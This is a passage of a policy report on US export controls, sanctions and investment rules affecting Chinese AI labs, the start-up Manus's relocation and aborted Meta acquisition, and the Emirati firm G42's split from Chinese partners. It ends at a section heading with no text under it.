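Commerce's authority is weakest over chips that have already been exported. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data centres "contestable". But even without losing in court, an operator in Johor that keeps its Chinese customers may never get another shipment from Nvidia.

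This works much like a secondary sanction, although the legal tool is an export control. Washington is threatening a Malaysian company with a penalty for serving a Chinese one, over machines that are already in Malaysia. Countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions or new licence requirements for chips, and foreigners who take part could be added to the Entity List, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is unusual for an export control.

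The rule makes no distinction between Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, and Moonshot, which apparently isn't.

### Why are the new models late?

The first reports of delays came out a week after the rule took effect, but the rule may not explain all of them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on anonymous people familiar with the labs, distinguishes two causes.

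Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of these people said it was late partly because American labs had improved their safeguards against distillation. Zhipu was already behind schedule before the chip rule and had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If so, Zhipu must have been counting on American chips abroad almost two years after Commerce put it on the Entity List.

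Moonshot has usually released a major model every six months. It expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Cornelißen calculates that Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027. Moonshot may still keep some of its access through licences or by staying under the threshold.

Moonshot also faces safeguards against distillation, which are separate from the restrictions on chips. It reportedly switched to distilling Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). An export licence would not get Moonshot past these safeguards, and stronger safeguards at Anthropic would not reduce its chip supply.

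Limits on distillation and limits on chips make each other worse, because distillation is partly a substitute for computing power. A lab that trains on good answers from another model can skip some of the expensive trial and error needed to produce them itself. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, found Chinese organisations distilling American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to offset the chip controls. If American labs stop this, Chinese labs will need more chips just as chips become harder to rent.

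The effect of the delays on Zhipu is uncertain. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times its size. If that is right, Zhipu can improve its products for a while without the larger model.

Labs can also find chips in China. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That is about one and a half times the capacity Mistral hopes to have by the end of the decade. The estimate is hard to check, and most of those chips may belong to larger companies. SemiAnalysis expects the labs to train their models in China and use foreign data centres to answer users' requests. Answering requests is easier to spread over many small sites than training.

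### How data centres responded

South-East Asian operators began looking for other customers almost immediately. The Business Times reported in November that data centres in Asia were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand. The rule gives them another reason to seek American clients, because its licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries exempts qualifying American-headquartered companies. An operator with an American tenant may therefore find it easier to get new hardware than one with a local tenant.

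The price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in November, according to an index The Business Times quotes. One would expect a fall if Chinese labs were leaving, but this one is small and rental prices move for many reasons. A larger sign of disruption is the $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that SemiAnalysis had counted as delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of the delayed contracts may go ahead once the operators have licences.

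Malaysia's government planned to warn data centres about companies on American blacklists after The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix was running Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Since July 2025, Malaysia had already required anyone sending American AI chips on to another country to give notice first.

A check for blacklisted companies would catch Zhipu but not Moonshot. To comply with the November rule, an operator has to ask where each customer is headquartered and who owns it. Some operators may find it simpler to refuse every Chinese customer, including those well below the threshold, which would be the kind of over-compliance that banks practise.

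### Where the labs' revenue comes from

Export controls leave a lab's sales alone, but blocking would not, and the three labs have different amounts to lose from it.

Zhipu earned most of its early revenue by installing models on customers' own machines, mainly for Chinese institutions. This business made up about 85 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2025, according to its listing documents. Those customers pay in yuan and could keep doing so if the US blocked Zhipu. Zhipu has since expanded abroad with cheap coding subscriptions, which would be much more vulnerable.

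Moonshot is more exposed, although it has the cleanest record of the three on the Entity List. Chinese media reported in early 2026 that its overseas revenue had overtaken its domestic revenue. Foreign developers typically pay by card or through American platforms, and blocking would cut off both. DeepSeek does not publish its revenue, but it gives its app away and charges very little for access to its models, so it may have the least income at risk. Blocking would still remove its app from Apple's and Google's stores.

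### Could blocking a lab stop others from using its models?

All three labs publish open-weight models. A US company that runs one of Moonshot's Kimi models on its own servers may never have signed a contract with Moonshot or paid it anything. If OFAC blocked Moonshot, it could certainly forbid the company from buying Moonshot's support or custom training, but it is much less clear whether OFAC could forbid the company from continuing to use the model.

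The main obstacle is an exemption in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which Congress added in 1988 and widened in 1994. It bars the president from using the Act to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials in any format or medium. The Act's examples include publications, films, photographs, artworks and CD-ROMs. OFAC reads the exemption as covering existing works, but not work that an American commissions from a blocked party or pays it to improve.

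In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against two Chinese apps, TikTok and WeChat, but American courts stopped the bans before they took effect. In the TikTok case, Judge Carl Nichols held that the ban probably violated IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. The government argued that it was regulating business services such as hosting and app stores, not the videos. Nichols replied that the ban's purpose and effect were to restrict the flow of information, which IEEPA forbids even when done indirectly. Another judge reached a similar conclusion in a case brought by TikTok users in Pennsylvania.

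In the WeChat ruling, Judge Laurel Beeler instead found serious questions about freedom of speech, because many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app. That reasoning would help the Ohio company less, since it can choose from many other models.

None of these rulings was final, and the Biden administration withdrew the bans in 2021 before an appeals court could decide. The rulings are also an imperfect guide to model weights, because the judges were protecting the videos and messages that people sent through the apps and did not need to decide whether an app's own code was informational material.

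Weights arguably fall within the exemption because they are a finished file, published free to everyone, which resembles a CD-ROM more than a service. The government could respond that weights are a working part of a machine and that nobody reads them for information. Given how broadly Congress wrote the exemption, the argument for protecting a file that already exists seems somewhat stronger, but a court could reasonably go either way. The protection would be weak for DeepSeek's app, which produces new answers on the company's own servers.

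The Ohio company could also argue that Moonshot has no interest in the downloaded model, since blocking applies only to property in which the blocked party has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that OFAC could not block certain computer programs on a cryptocurrency network because nobody could own, alter or control them. Moonshot similarly can't switch off or take back a downloaded model. But it normally keeps the copyright, which gives it an interest that those programs' developers lacked.

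Congress could remove the problem by passing a law that does not depend on IEEPA, as it did with TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025.

Blocking could still make the models harder to get. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, is an American company and would probably have to close Moonshot's account, though other users could post copies. American cloud companies that offer Kimi models might drop them as a precaution. Users outside the United States would be freer to use the models, including Emirati developers, who have already built on Chinese open-weight models. The exemption protects Moonshot much less than it protects these users, because none of this use would bring the lab revenue.

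### What Zhipu could still do, and what blocking would end

The difference between Zhipu's present position and full blocking is larger than the word "blacklist", which the press uses for both, would suggest.

| Activity | While on the Entity List | If OFAC blocked Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Buying Nvidia chips | Needs a licence that Commerce would probably refuse | Forbidden without licences from both Commerce and OFAC |
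| Selling subscriptions to Americans | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Taking dollars from a customer in Jakarta | Allowed | The American bank handling the payment would have to freeze it |
| Having American shareholders | Allowed if they buy on the Hong Kong exchange | They could neither sell nor buy without a licence |
| Employing an American engineer in Beijing | Allowed, with limits on the technology the engineer may share | Forbidden |
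| Selling to a Chinese ministry in yuan | Allowed | No American ban if the deal has no US link, but the ministry's bank might worry about secondary sanctions |
| Publishing an open-weight model | Allowed | Existing copies would keep working, but American sites might remove them |

Blocking would add little to Zhipu's already severe problems with chips. It would mainly affect the company's foreign sales, American shareholders and dollar payments, and Zhipu could survive losing all three if Chinese customers and state funds made up the difference. Moonshot has already lost much of its legal access to chips abroad without being on any list, and blocking would also take away the foreign customers who help pay for the access it still has.

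## Manus: a start-up that moved from China to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research or travel booking with little human help. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta bought the company that December, but the Chinese government then made Meta undo the purchase.

The United States never sanctioned Manus. The American measure that mattered most was the Treasury's outbound investment rule, which applies to American investors, not to the companies they invest in.

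### Benchmark's investment

Butterfly Effect began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. Its first product was a browser extension that let users access several companies' models in one place. The company registered a parent company in Singapore in August 2023, almost two years before its founders moved there, according to TechNode's *Manus trims China team, relocates core staff to Singapore headquarters* (2025).

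The company launched Manus in March 2025, and demand was so high that resellers asked more than 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) for an invitation. Its co-founder Ji Yichao said Manus ran on Anthropic's Claude and on versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that the company had fine-tuned (trained further for its own purposes) (Fortune (2025)).

In April the Californian venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect. SiliconANGLE's *Chinese startup behind Manus reportedly raises $75M in funding* (2025) put the company's new value at about $500 million, five times the previous figure. The US Treasury then began asking whether Benchmark had complied with the outbound investment rule. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly approved the deal on the grounds that Manus relied on other companies' models and that its holding company was not Chinese.

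The Treasury has not announced any penalty against Benchmark. In July 2026, the Treasury fined Amidi $200,000 for failing to report an investment of only $92,500, according to AiSeek's *U.S. Treasury proposes expanding high-tech investment restrictions on China* (2026), a machine-written summary.

### Which AI investments the rule covers

The current rule is based partly on the computing thresholds that affect investment in Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek, and partly on what an AI system is for. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) describes the Treasury's October 2026 proposal to replace the rule's tiers with a general ban.

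| AI system the Chinese company develops | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10²³ operations, or intended for uses such as controlling robots | Investor must notify the Treasury | Prohibited |
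| Any other AI system | Unrestricted | Prohibited |

The proposal would implement the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which became law on 18 December 2025. The Act gives the existing programme a firmer legal basis and extends it to countries including Russia and Iran. It also lets the Treasury force an investor to sell a prohibited stake. The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue the new regulations, according to Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), and the 2025 rule applies in the meantime.

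The new rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would still exempt stock purchases, according to Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). In *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), the research firm Rhodium Group calls the prohibitions uncharacteristically broad for this administration.

A general ban might stop fewer deals than its breadth suggests. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports only about 100 notifications for AI and semiconductors combined in the programme's first 21 months. Many American investors may already have been avoiding Chinese AI companies.

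### When does a company count as Chinese?

A company can fall under the rule without being registered in China. The current rule and the COINS Act use somewhat different tests. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, includes the Act's text as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025).

| Fact about the company | Current rule | COINS Act |
|---|---|---|
| It is registered in China | Counts as Chinese | Counts as Chinese |
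| Its managers run it mainly from China | Counts | Counts |
| Chinese companies or the Chinese state own at least half | Counts | Counts |
| Ordinary Chinese citizens own at least half | Counts, unless they are also US citizens or permanent residents | Not in the definition |
| The Chinese state controls it | Counts | Counts |
| More than half of its revenue or spending comes from a Chinese subsidiary that does restricted work | Counts | Not in the definition |

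Suppose a start-up's founders live in Singapore, but $12 million of its $20 million annual spending goes on a Beijing subsidiary that trains a large model. Under the current rule, the Singapore parent counts as Chinese because the subsidiary accounts for 60 per cent of its spending. To change that, the company would have to move or dismiss many of the engineers as well as move its founders.

The treatment of ordinary citizens could matter even more to Chinese founders. Under the current rule, a company still counts as Chinese if its founders keep their Chinese citizenship and, together with other Chinese shareholders, own at least half of it, wherever they live. The COINS Act's definition counts Chinese companies, the state and senior political figures as owners, but not ordinary citizens. However, the definition is subject to the Treasury's regulations, so founders cannot yet rely on the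 difference.

When Benchmark invested, Butterfly Effect still had its headquarters and most of its staff in China. It therefore probably counted as Chinese despite its Singapore parent. Benchmark's better argument was that Manus ran on other companies' models, since building an agent on Claude takes very little training. The fine-tuned Qwen models weaken that argument, because the rule's definition of developing a system includes substantially modifying one.

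Whether Benchmark had to report its investment in Butterfly Effect may depend on whose computing power the Treasury counts. By the usual estimate, Alibaba needed about 8 × 10²³ operations to train even the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which is above the threshold for notification. Butterfly Effect's own fine-tuning would have used a tiny fraction of that. If the Treasury counted Alibaba's work as well, Benchmark may have had to report the investment, but the rules would not have prohibited it. The October proposal has no computing threshold, so an investor in Benchmark's position would have to argue that an agent built on other companies' models is not an AI system.

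### The move to Singapore

The three founders moved to Singapore in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *The startup behind Manus AI shuts down its entire China team*. The head of product, Zhang Tao, confirmed in June that the headquarters had moved too. In July the company laid off much of its Chinese workforce of about 120 and transferred key engineers to Singapore. It also opened offices in Tokyo and in San Mateo, California.

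Manus stopped serving China at about the same time, and visitors there began seeing a notice on its website that the service was unavailable in their region. In March it had announced a partnership with Alibaba's Qwen team, but it did not release the Chinese version it had been preparing.

The company told Chinese media that it was moving to improve efficiency. Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Startups Look Overseas to Cash In on More Mature Markets* (2025) instead attributes the move to US investment restrictions and a wish for better access to foreign markets. Benchmark invested before the founders left, so the move could have been a condition of that investment only if they had promised it in advance. The move would have made later American investment easier and helped with American customers wary of Chinese software.

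Moving was fairly easy because Manus had no large model of its own to train. It needed engineers, code and access to other companies' models, all of which it could get in Singapore. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so leaving the country also removed a threat to Manus's product. To move, a frontier lab would have to replace its data centres, relocate a much larger research staff and probably get American export licences for new chips. Several Chinese labs instead rented chips abroad and kept their researchers at home.

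### Meta's purchase and Beijing's order

By December 2025, Manus had annual recurring revenue of about $100 million. Meta bought the company on 29 December for more than $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would end its operations in China.

US investment policy favours such a purchase. The COINS Act, signed 11 days earlier, exempts an American buyer who acquires everything a Chinese owner holds in a company outside China. The obstacle came from Beijing:

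- In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began reviewing whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment.
- In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had called two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing and then barred them from leaving China. It is unclear when they could travel abroad again.
- On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning agency, ordered the parties to cancel the acquisition. Meta maintained that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law".
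- In June Meta cut Manus off from its data systems, Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*.
- On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again. It told some users that it would delete data they had created since Meta bought it, and gave them until 23 August to make copies (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

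Beijing had little formal authority over a sale between a Singapore company and an American one. But the founders were Chinese citizens who had gone back to Beijing for a meeting, and Meta earned about $18 billion from advertisers based in China in 2024, around 11 per cent of its revenue. Meta has not said that this influenced its decision, but with that much Chinese business it had good reason not to fight over a $2 billion acquisition, much as Total had good reason to leave Iran.

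Manus's early investors then arranged to buy it back. In July they were discussing a price of $2 billion in a deal that would make Tencent the largest shareholder without giving it control, and Benchmark had declined to take part, according to DoNews' *消息称腾讯牵头回购Manus*, which summarises a Financial Times report. On 8 October the company said it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also invested, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The expected valuation was $4 billion, about twice what Meta had paid (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*).

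### How Beijing limits departures

For years, China's government has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export without a licence. In 2020 it added some AI technologies, including the kind of recommendation system that TikTok uses. Sending controlled software from a Beijing company to its Singapore parent can count as an export. Whether the catalogue covered Manus's software is debatable, since much of the software's ability came from Claude.

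The April order instead relied on China's security review of foreign investment. Under rules in force since January 2021, the government can block foreigners from taking control of Chinese companies in sensitive fields such as information technology. Manus was by then a Singapore company with almost no business in China, so Beijing was interpreting "investment in China" very broadly. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the government as asserting authority over strategically important technology that Chinese engineers had developed in China. On that view, moving abroad later would not exempt a company from review.

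Beijing has also become more cautious about American investment in companies that stay in China. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that officials had told several technology companies, including Moonshot, to refuse American capital unless the government approved it. A Chinese lab may therefore need permission from Beijing for an investment that the US Treasury also restricts.

Beijing was also considering restricting foreign access to technology from some leading Chinese labs, according to Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026). The government could stop a lab from publishing its next model or serving foreigners, but it could not withdraw copies already downloaded. Such restrictions could hurt companies that had left China but still built on Chinese models, as Manus did with Qwen.

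### Other start-ups that moved

HeyGen, which makes AI-generated video presenters, left China earlier than Manus did, and more completely. It began in Shenzhen in 2020, moved to Los Angeles and asked its Chinese investors to sell their shares to Americans. Benchmark led a $60 million investment in the company in 2024, before the outbound investment rule took effect. Selling the Chinese stakes addressed the ownership test, which moving the headquarters alone would not have done.

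Genspark, another agent developer, had offices in Singapore and Palo Alto and no team or business in China when The Information described it in 2025. It had 24 employees. Like Manus, companies this small can relocate without moving a large computing cluster.

The Manus order seems to have discouraged other start-ups from leaving China. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that start-ups founded in China dropped plans to move abroad in search of foreign investors or partners. China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026) cites Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, who sees the case as a sign that Beijing will no longer tolerate companies getting round its rules by moving. Critics call such a move "Singapore-washing" when the company keeps working ties to China.

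### What Manus gained and lost

Moving to Singapore gave Manus a better position under US investment rules, secure access to American models and an American buyer. In return it gave up the Chinese market and many of its staff. It then lost the buyer, and for a time two of its founders could not leave China.

Manus's annualised revenue still reportedly rose from $100 million when Meta bought it to about $500 million by June 2026. Early investors who sold to Meta and stayed out of the buyback, as Benchmark apparently did, probably made a large profit. Meta may have lost the most, since it had spent months integrating a product it then had to give up.

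The new shareholders could reduce the benefit Manus gained by moving. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are more than half owned by companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. It is unclear whether this rule affects Manus, because Manus has not published its ownership and its investors' funds may be registered in several countries. Its ownership would also matter to any American venture fund that wanted to invest.

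Manus also plans to hire in China again, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). It has considered becoming a joint venture registered in China, which would prepare it for a share sale in Hong Kong in 2027 or later. That structure would probably satisfy Beijing, but the venture would count as Chinese under both the current US rule and the COINS Act. American funds could buy its shares once it listed on the Hong Kong exchange, but the Treasury's proposal would bar them from financing it before then.

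## G42: an Emirati developer that gave up Chinese partners

G42 is an Abu Dhabi company that runs data centres and develops AI, with other businesses in biotechnology and mapping. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and brother of its president, founded it in 2018, according to The Wire China. Its investors include Mubadala, an Emirati sovereign wealth fund, and the American private equity firm Silver Lake.

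Manus moved to another country to improve its access to American money and models, while G42 stayed in Abu Dhabi and instead changed its suppliers, investments and partners. The United States never put G42 on the Entity List or imposed financial sanctions on it.

### Washington's suspicions

American officials worried that G42 would pass US technology to China. In 2023, officials including CIA director William Burns and commerce secretary Gina Raimondo urged the Emiratis to cut the company's Chinese ties. Officials also raised the possibility of sanctions, according to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation from that November.

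On 3 January 2024 a letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) asked Raimondo to consider putting G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List. The chairman, Mike Gallagher, wanted a detailed explanation by 2 February for any company that Commerce decided not to list. The letter made three main allegations:

- G42 worked with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and the genetics company BGI. Huawei and several BGI subsidiaries were already on the Entity List, and G42 could give them computing power that they could not buy themselves.
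- G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was affiliated with a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that supported China's military and human rights abuses.
- Microsoft, Dell and other American companies sold technology to G42 that could end up with its Chinese affiliates.

Most of the letter describes connections between people and companies rather than a particular shipment that was diverted. Those connections could justify an investigation, but they are weaker evidence for a listing.

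G42 denied the New York Times report and said that since 2022 it had had a strategy of not engaging with Chinese companies, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE's G42 to Pare Back China Presence*. This is hard to reconcile with EnterpriseAM's report that G42 launched 42XFund, a $10 billion technology fund based in Shanghai, in 2022.

### What G42 changed

G42 started by moving away from Chinese hardware. Fortune (2023) reported that in December 2023 Xiao said the company would phase out purchases from Huawei, which had supplied servers and other data-centre equipment. Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 had to choose a side to keep its access to American chips, and that "we simply cannot do much more with [previous] Chinese partners", as quoted by Al-Monitor (2023).

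By February 2024, G42 had reportedly gone on to sell its Chinese holdings, including a stake of about $100 million in ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Xiao said G42 therefore no longer needed a physical presence in China.

In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, developed in consultation with both governments. It commits them to obey American and international trade and security laws, according to wallstreet-online's *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in Abu Dhabi's G42 to Accelerate AI Development*. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* adds that Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used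 its technology.

The agreement is between two companies, but the Biden administration "largely orchestrated" it, according to a New York Times report cited in GZERO Media's *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates*. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, later called the deal a positive development because it had pushed out Huawei (Fortune, 2024).

### Chips for Abu Dhabi

In October 2023, two months before Xiao's announcement, Commerce extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the UAE and many other countries. G42 then needed US permission for each large purchase of these chips, even though it was not on any US sanctions or export-control list.

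Microsoft obtained licences for its own Emirati data centres before G42 got permission to buy on a large scale. G42's permissions came in three stages.

| Date | What the US government offered | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | A preliminary plan for up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE, including 100,000 for G42 | Further agreement on security, and licences for the chips |
| November 2025 | Permission for G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips | Security and reporting requirements |
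| July 2026 | Advanced chips without a licence for G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless Commerce decides otherwise |

The quantities in the first two rows come from Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report that opposes the sales.

Most of the chips are meant for a 5-gigawatt campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi. A GB300 needs roughly 2 to 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 500,000 chips would use at least a gigawatt. Under the May 2025 plan, the campus would therefore take four or five years to fill. The 35,000 chips approved that November would use less than half of the first 200 megawatts.

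G42 will not use most of this computing power itself. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a project with OpenAI and other American companies. According to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*, American customers are expected to use and sell the computing power from G42's facility. G42 also buys chips from Cerebras, which makes it less dependent on Nvidia. But Cerebras is a Californian company, so G42 still depends on the Commerce Department as much as before.

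In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system for its data centres. American officials would use it to check that nobody was accessing G42's chips in breach of US export rules. The Microsoft agreement had relied on a company to supervise G42, but this system would let the US government check compliance directly.

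The July rule came after the UAE had helped the United States in the war with Iran. The UAE also promised to match its domestic spending on AI infrastructure with investment in the United States, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), also lets Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, receive advanced chips in the UAE without licences. Other Emirati companies still need a licence or separate approval. G42's own approval does not override controls on prohibited users and uses, so G42 could not simply pass the chips on to Huawei.

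### Becoming an American company

Under the rule, G42 and Core42 are expected to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, but the rule does not define the phrase. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. According to TNW's account of the report, the executives had made no final decision.

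If a new Delaware company owned mainly by American investors bought G42, the buyer would be a US person, and its subsidiaries in Abu Dhabi would be in much the same legal position as DeepMind. The US government could give the parent company orders instead of hinting that it might blacklist G42.

The July rule lets G42 apply to keep its approval without becoming American, although Commerce could refuse. American ownership would not guarantee permanent access either, since Commerce could change the rules for American companies in the UAE. In June 2026, Commerce barred foreigners from using two models made by Anthropic, an American company. TNW's claim that American ownership is the only arrangement G42 would not have to renew therefore seems too strong.

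### Why a private threat was enough

If the United States had put G42 on the Entity List in 2023, three US companies, Microsoft, Dell and Cerebras, would have lost business, and G42 was Cerebras's biggest customer. The UAE would also have had a reason to buy more from Huawei. Once listed, G42 would have had less reason to make costly changes, unless it trusted Washington to reverse the decision.

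A private threat avoided most of those drawbacks. G42 kept buying from American companies while it made the changes, and the Emirati government did not have to respond to a public punishment. The United States published no decision that G42 could challenge in court. MiraclePlus, by contrast, said nobody had contacted it before the United States blocked it, so it had no chance to make changes first.

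The Jerusalem Post, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says that the CIA sent an officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to assess whether the United States could trust G42. Emirati officials learned through Gannon what changes Washington expected.

The threat was credible to G42 because Washington had already carried out a similar one against one of its suppliers. The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and later used the foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off from many of the chips made for it abroad.

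Because the terms of the bargain are secret, outsiders can't compare what G42 did with what Washington asked for, and other foreign labs can't use the terms as a guide. Having to guess at the government's limits also encourages those labs to over-comply.

Access to chips seems to have mattered most to G42. Xiao gave it as the reason for dropping Chinese hardware, which he announced soon after the licence requirement was extended to the UAE. Gallagher's letter came a month later, so it cannot have prompted the break with Huawei, but it may have sped up the sale of the Chinese investments.

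G42's Emirati backers could have provided $1.5 billion themselves, but Microsoft's investment also brought G42 closer to a major American cloud provider and made it easier for American officials to defend later chip sales.

Dollar payments hardly feature in public accounts of the negotiations. Blocking sanctions would have done G42 enormous damage, because the Emirati currency is pegged to the dollar and the company's suppliers are American. But Washington did not need to impose them, because it could delay a chip licence instead.

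G42's Chinese ties also caused trouble for its investments in America. In 2021 a G42 affiliate bought about 1 per cent of Cerebras for $40 million. The ties later delayed Cerebras's plans to go public. A US government committee that reviews foreign investment cleared G42's involvement in March 2025, but by December Cerebras no longer listed it as an investor, Semafor (2025) reported.

### How complete was the break with China?

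Bloomberg (2024) reported in July that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over management of 42XFund, which held stakes in units of ByteDance and the Chinese online retailer JD.com. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees both Lunate and G42, so the assets stayed within his business empire after leaving G42.

The transfer gives G42's managers fewer reasons to deal with Chinese companies, which should reduce the risk of engineers sharing technology with them. It does much less to address any concern in Washington that the sheikh has interests on both sides. Pentagon officials also doubted G42's commitment to a full divestment, according to a Bloomberg report cited by EnterpriseAM.

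In October 2025, the Financial Times reported a more serious allegation, that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 of G42 technology reaching Huawei, and that China's military had used it to extend the range of air-to-air missiles. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), from a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, identifies the technology as flight software. The intelligence is not public.

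If the report is right, the transfer makes G42's later promises harder to take on trust, but it happened before the company's restructuring and so does not show that G42 broke them. The Trump administration approved the 35,000 chips less than a month after the report appeared, a decision that upset some American defence and security officials, according to Middle East Eye.

Helberg told Congress in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough checks, G42 had cut its Chinese ties. His statement is the clearest official endorsement of the separation, though it came from an administration that wanted to sell chips to the UAE.

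G42's changes also can't explain the chip approvals on their own. Democrats point out that a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, four days before the president's inauguration in January 2025. They suspect that the investment helped the UAE obtain chips. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and the timing does not prove that the investment led to the approvals. The UAE's help against Iran and its investments in America could also explain them. A foreign lab without the backing of a rich and strategically useful government could make the same changes as G42 and still not get the same chips.

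### K2 Think and its Chinese base model

In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), in Abu Dhabi, released a reasoning model called K2 Think. It is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. MBZUAI built it by taking Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight Alibaba model, and training it further on worked solutions and on problems whose answers a computer could check.

The university's Institute of Foundation Models developed K2 Think, though it is sometimes described as G42's model. G42 was a partner in the launch, and the public service ran on Cerebras hardware. G42 and the university are close. Gallagher noted in his letter that Xiao and Eric Xing, the university's president, both held leadership positions there.

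Using Qwen did not breach any general US export rule, because the university was downloading a Chinese model, not supplying American technology to China. Running the model on the university's own machines sends nothing to Alibaba. The unpublished terms of G42's deal might be stricter, but a commitment to replace Huawei servers and sell ByteDance shares would not require anyone to stop using Chinese open-weight models.

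With Qwen, the university still benefited from Alibaba's expensive early training, which is usually estimated to have taken about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The 35,000 chips that Commerce later approved for G42 could in theory perform that many operations in little more than a day, but the university would also need the data and skill to produce an equally good model.

The university soon stopped using Qwen for the series. In January 2026 it released K2 Think V2, built on a 70-billion-parameter model it had trained itself. There is no public evidence that Washington asked for the change. The change could still help with American customers, because the October order against Chinese AI in US civilian agencies might raise questions about a model built on Qwen.

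## An American lab that moves abroad

An American lab might move abroad if new regulation or a dispute with the government made staying unattractive. This would be the reverse of G42, which may become an American company to keep its supply of chips. If leaving would free the lab from US rules, strict rules might only send development elsewhere. According to the online essay *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, two particularly important questions are whether labs can "effectively move" and whether the United States can apply its AI regulation abroad.

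How US secondary sanctions would affect an American lab that moves abroad depends on what moves. A whole company could try to leave with its chips, money and models, or some of its researchers could resign and found a new lab in Europe. A lab that was always foreign could also build something that the US government had forbidden in the United States.

### The case that a company could not leave

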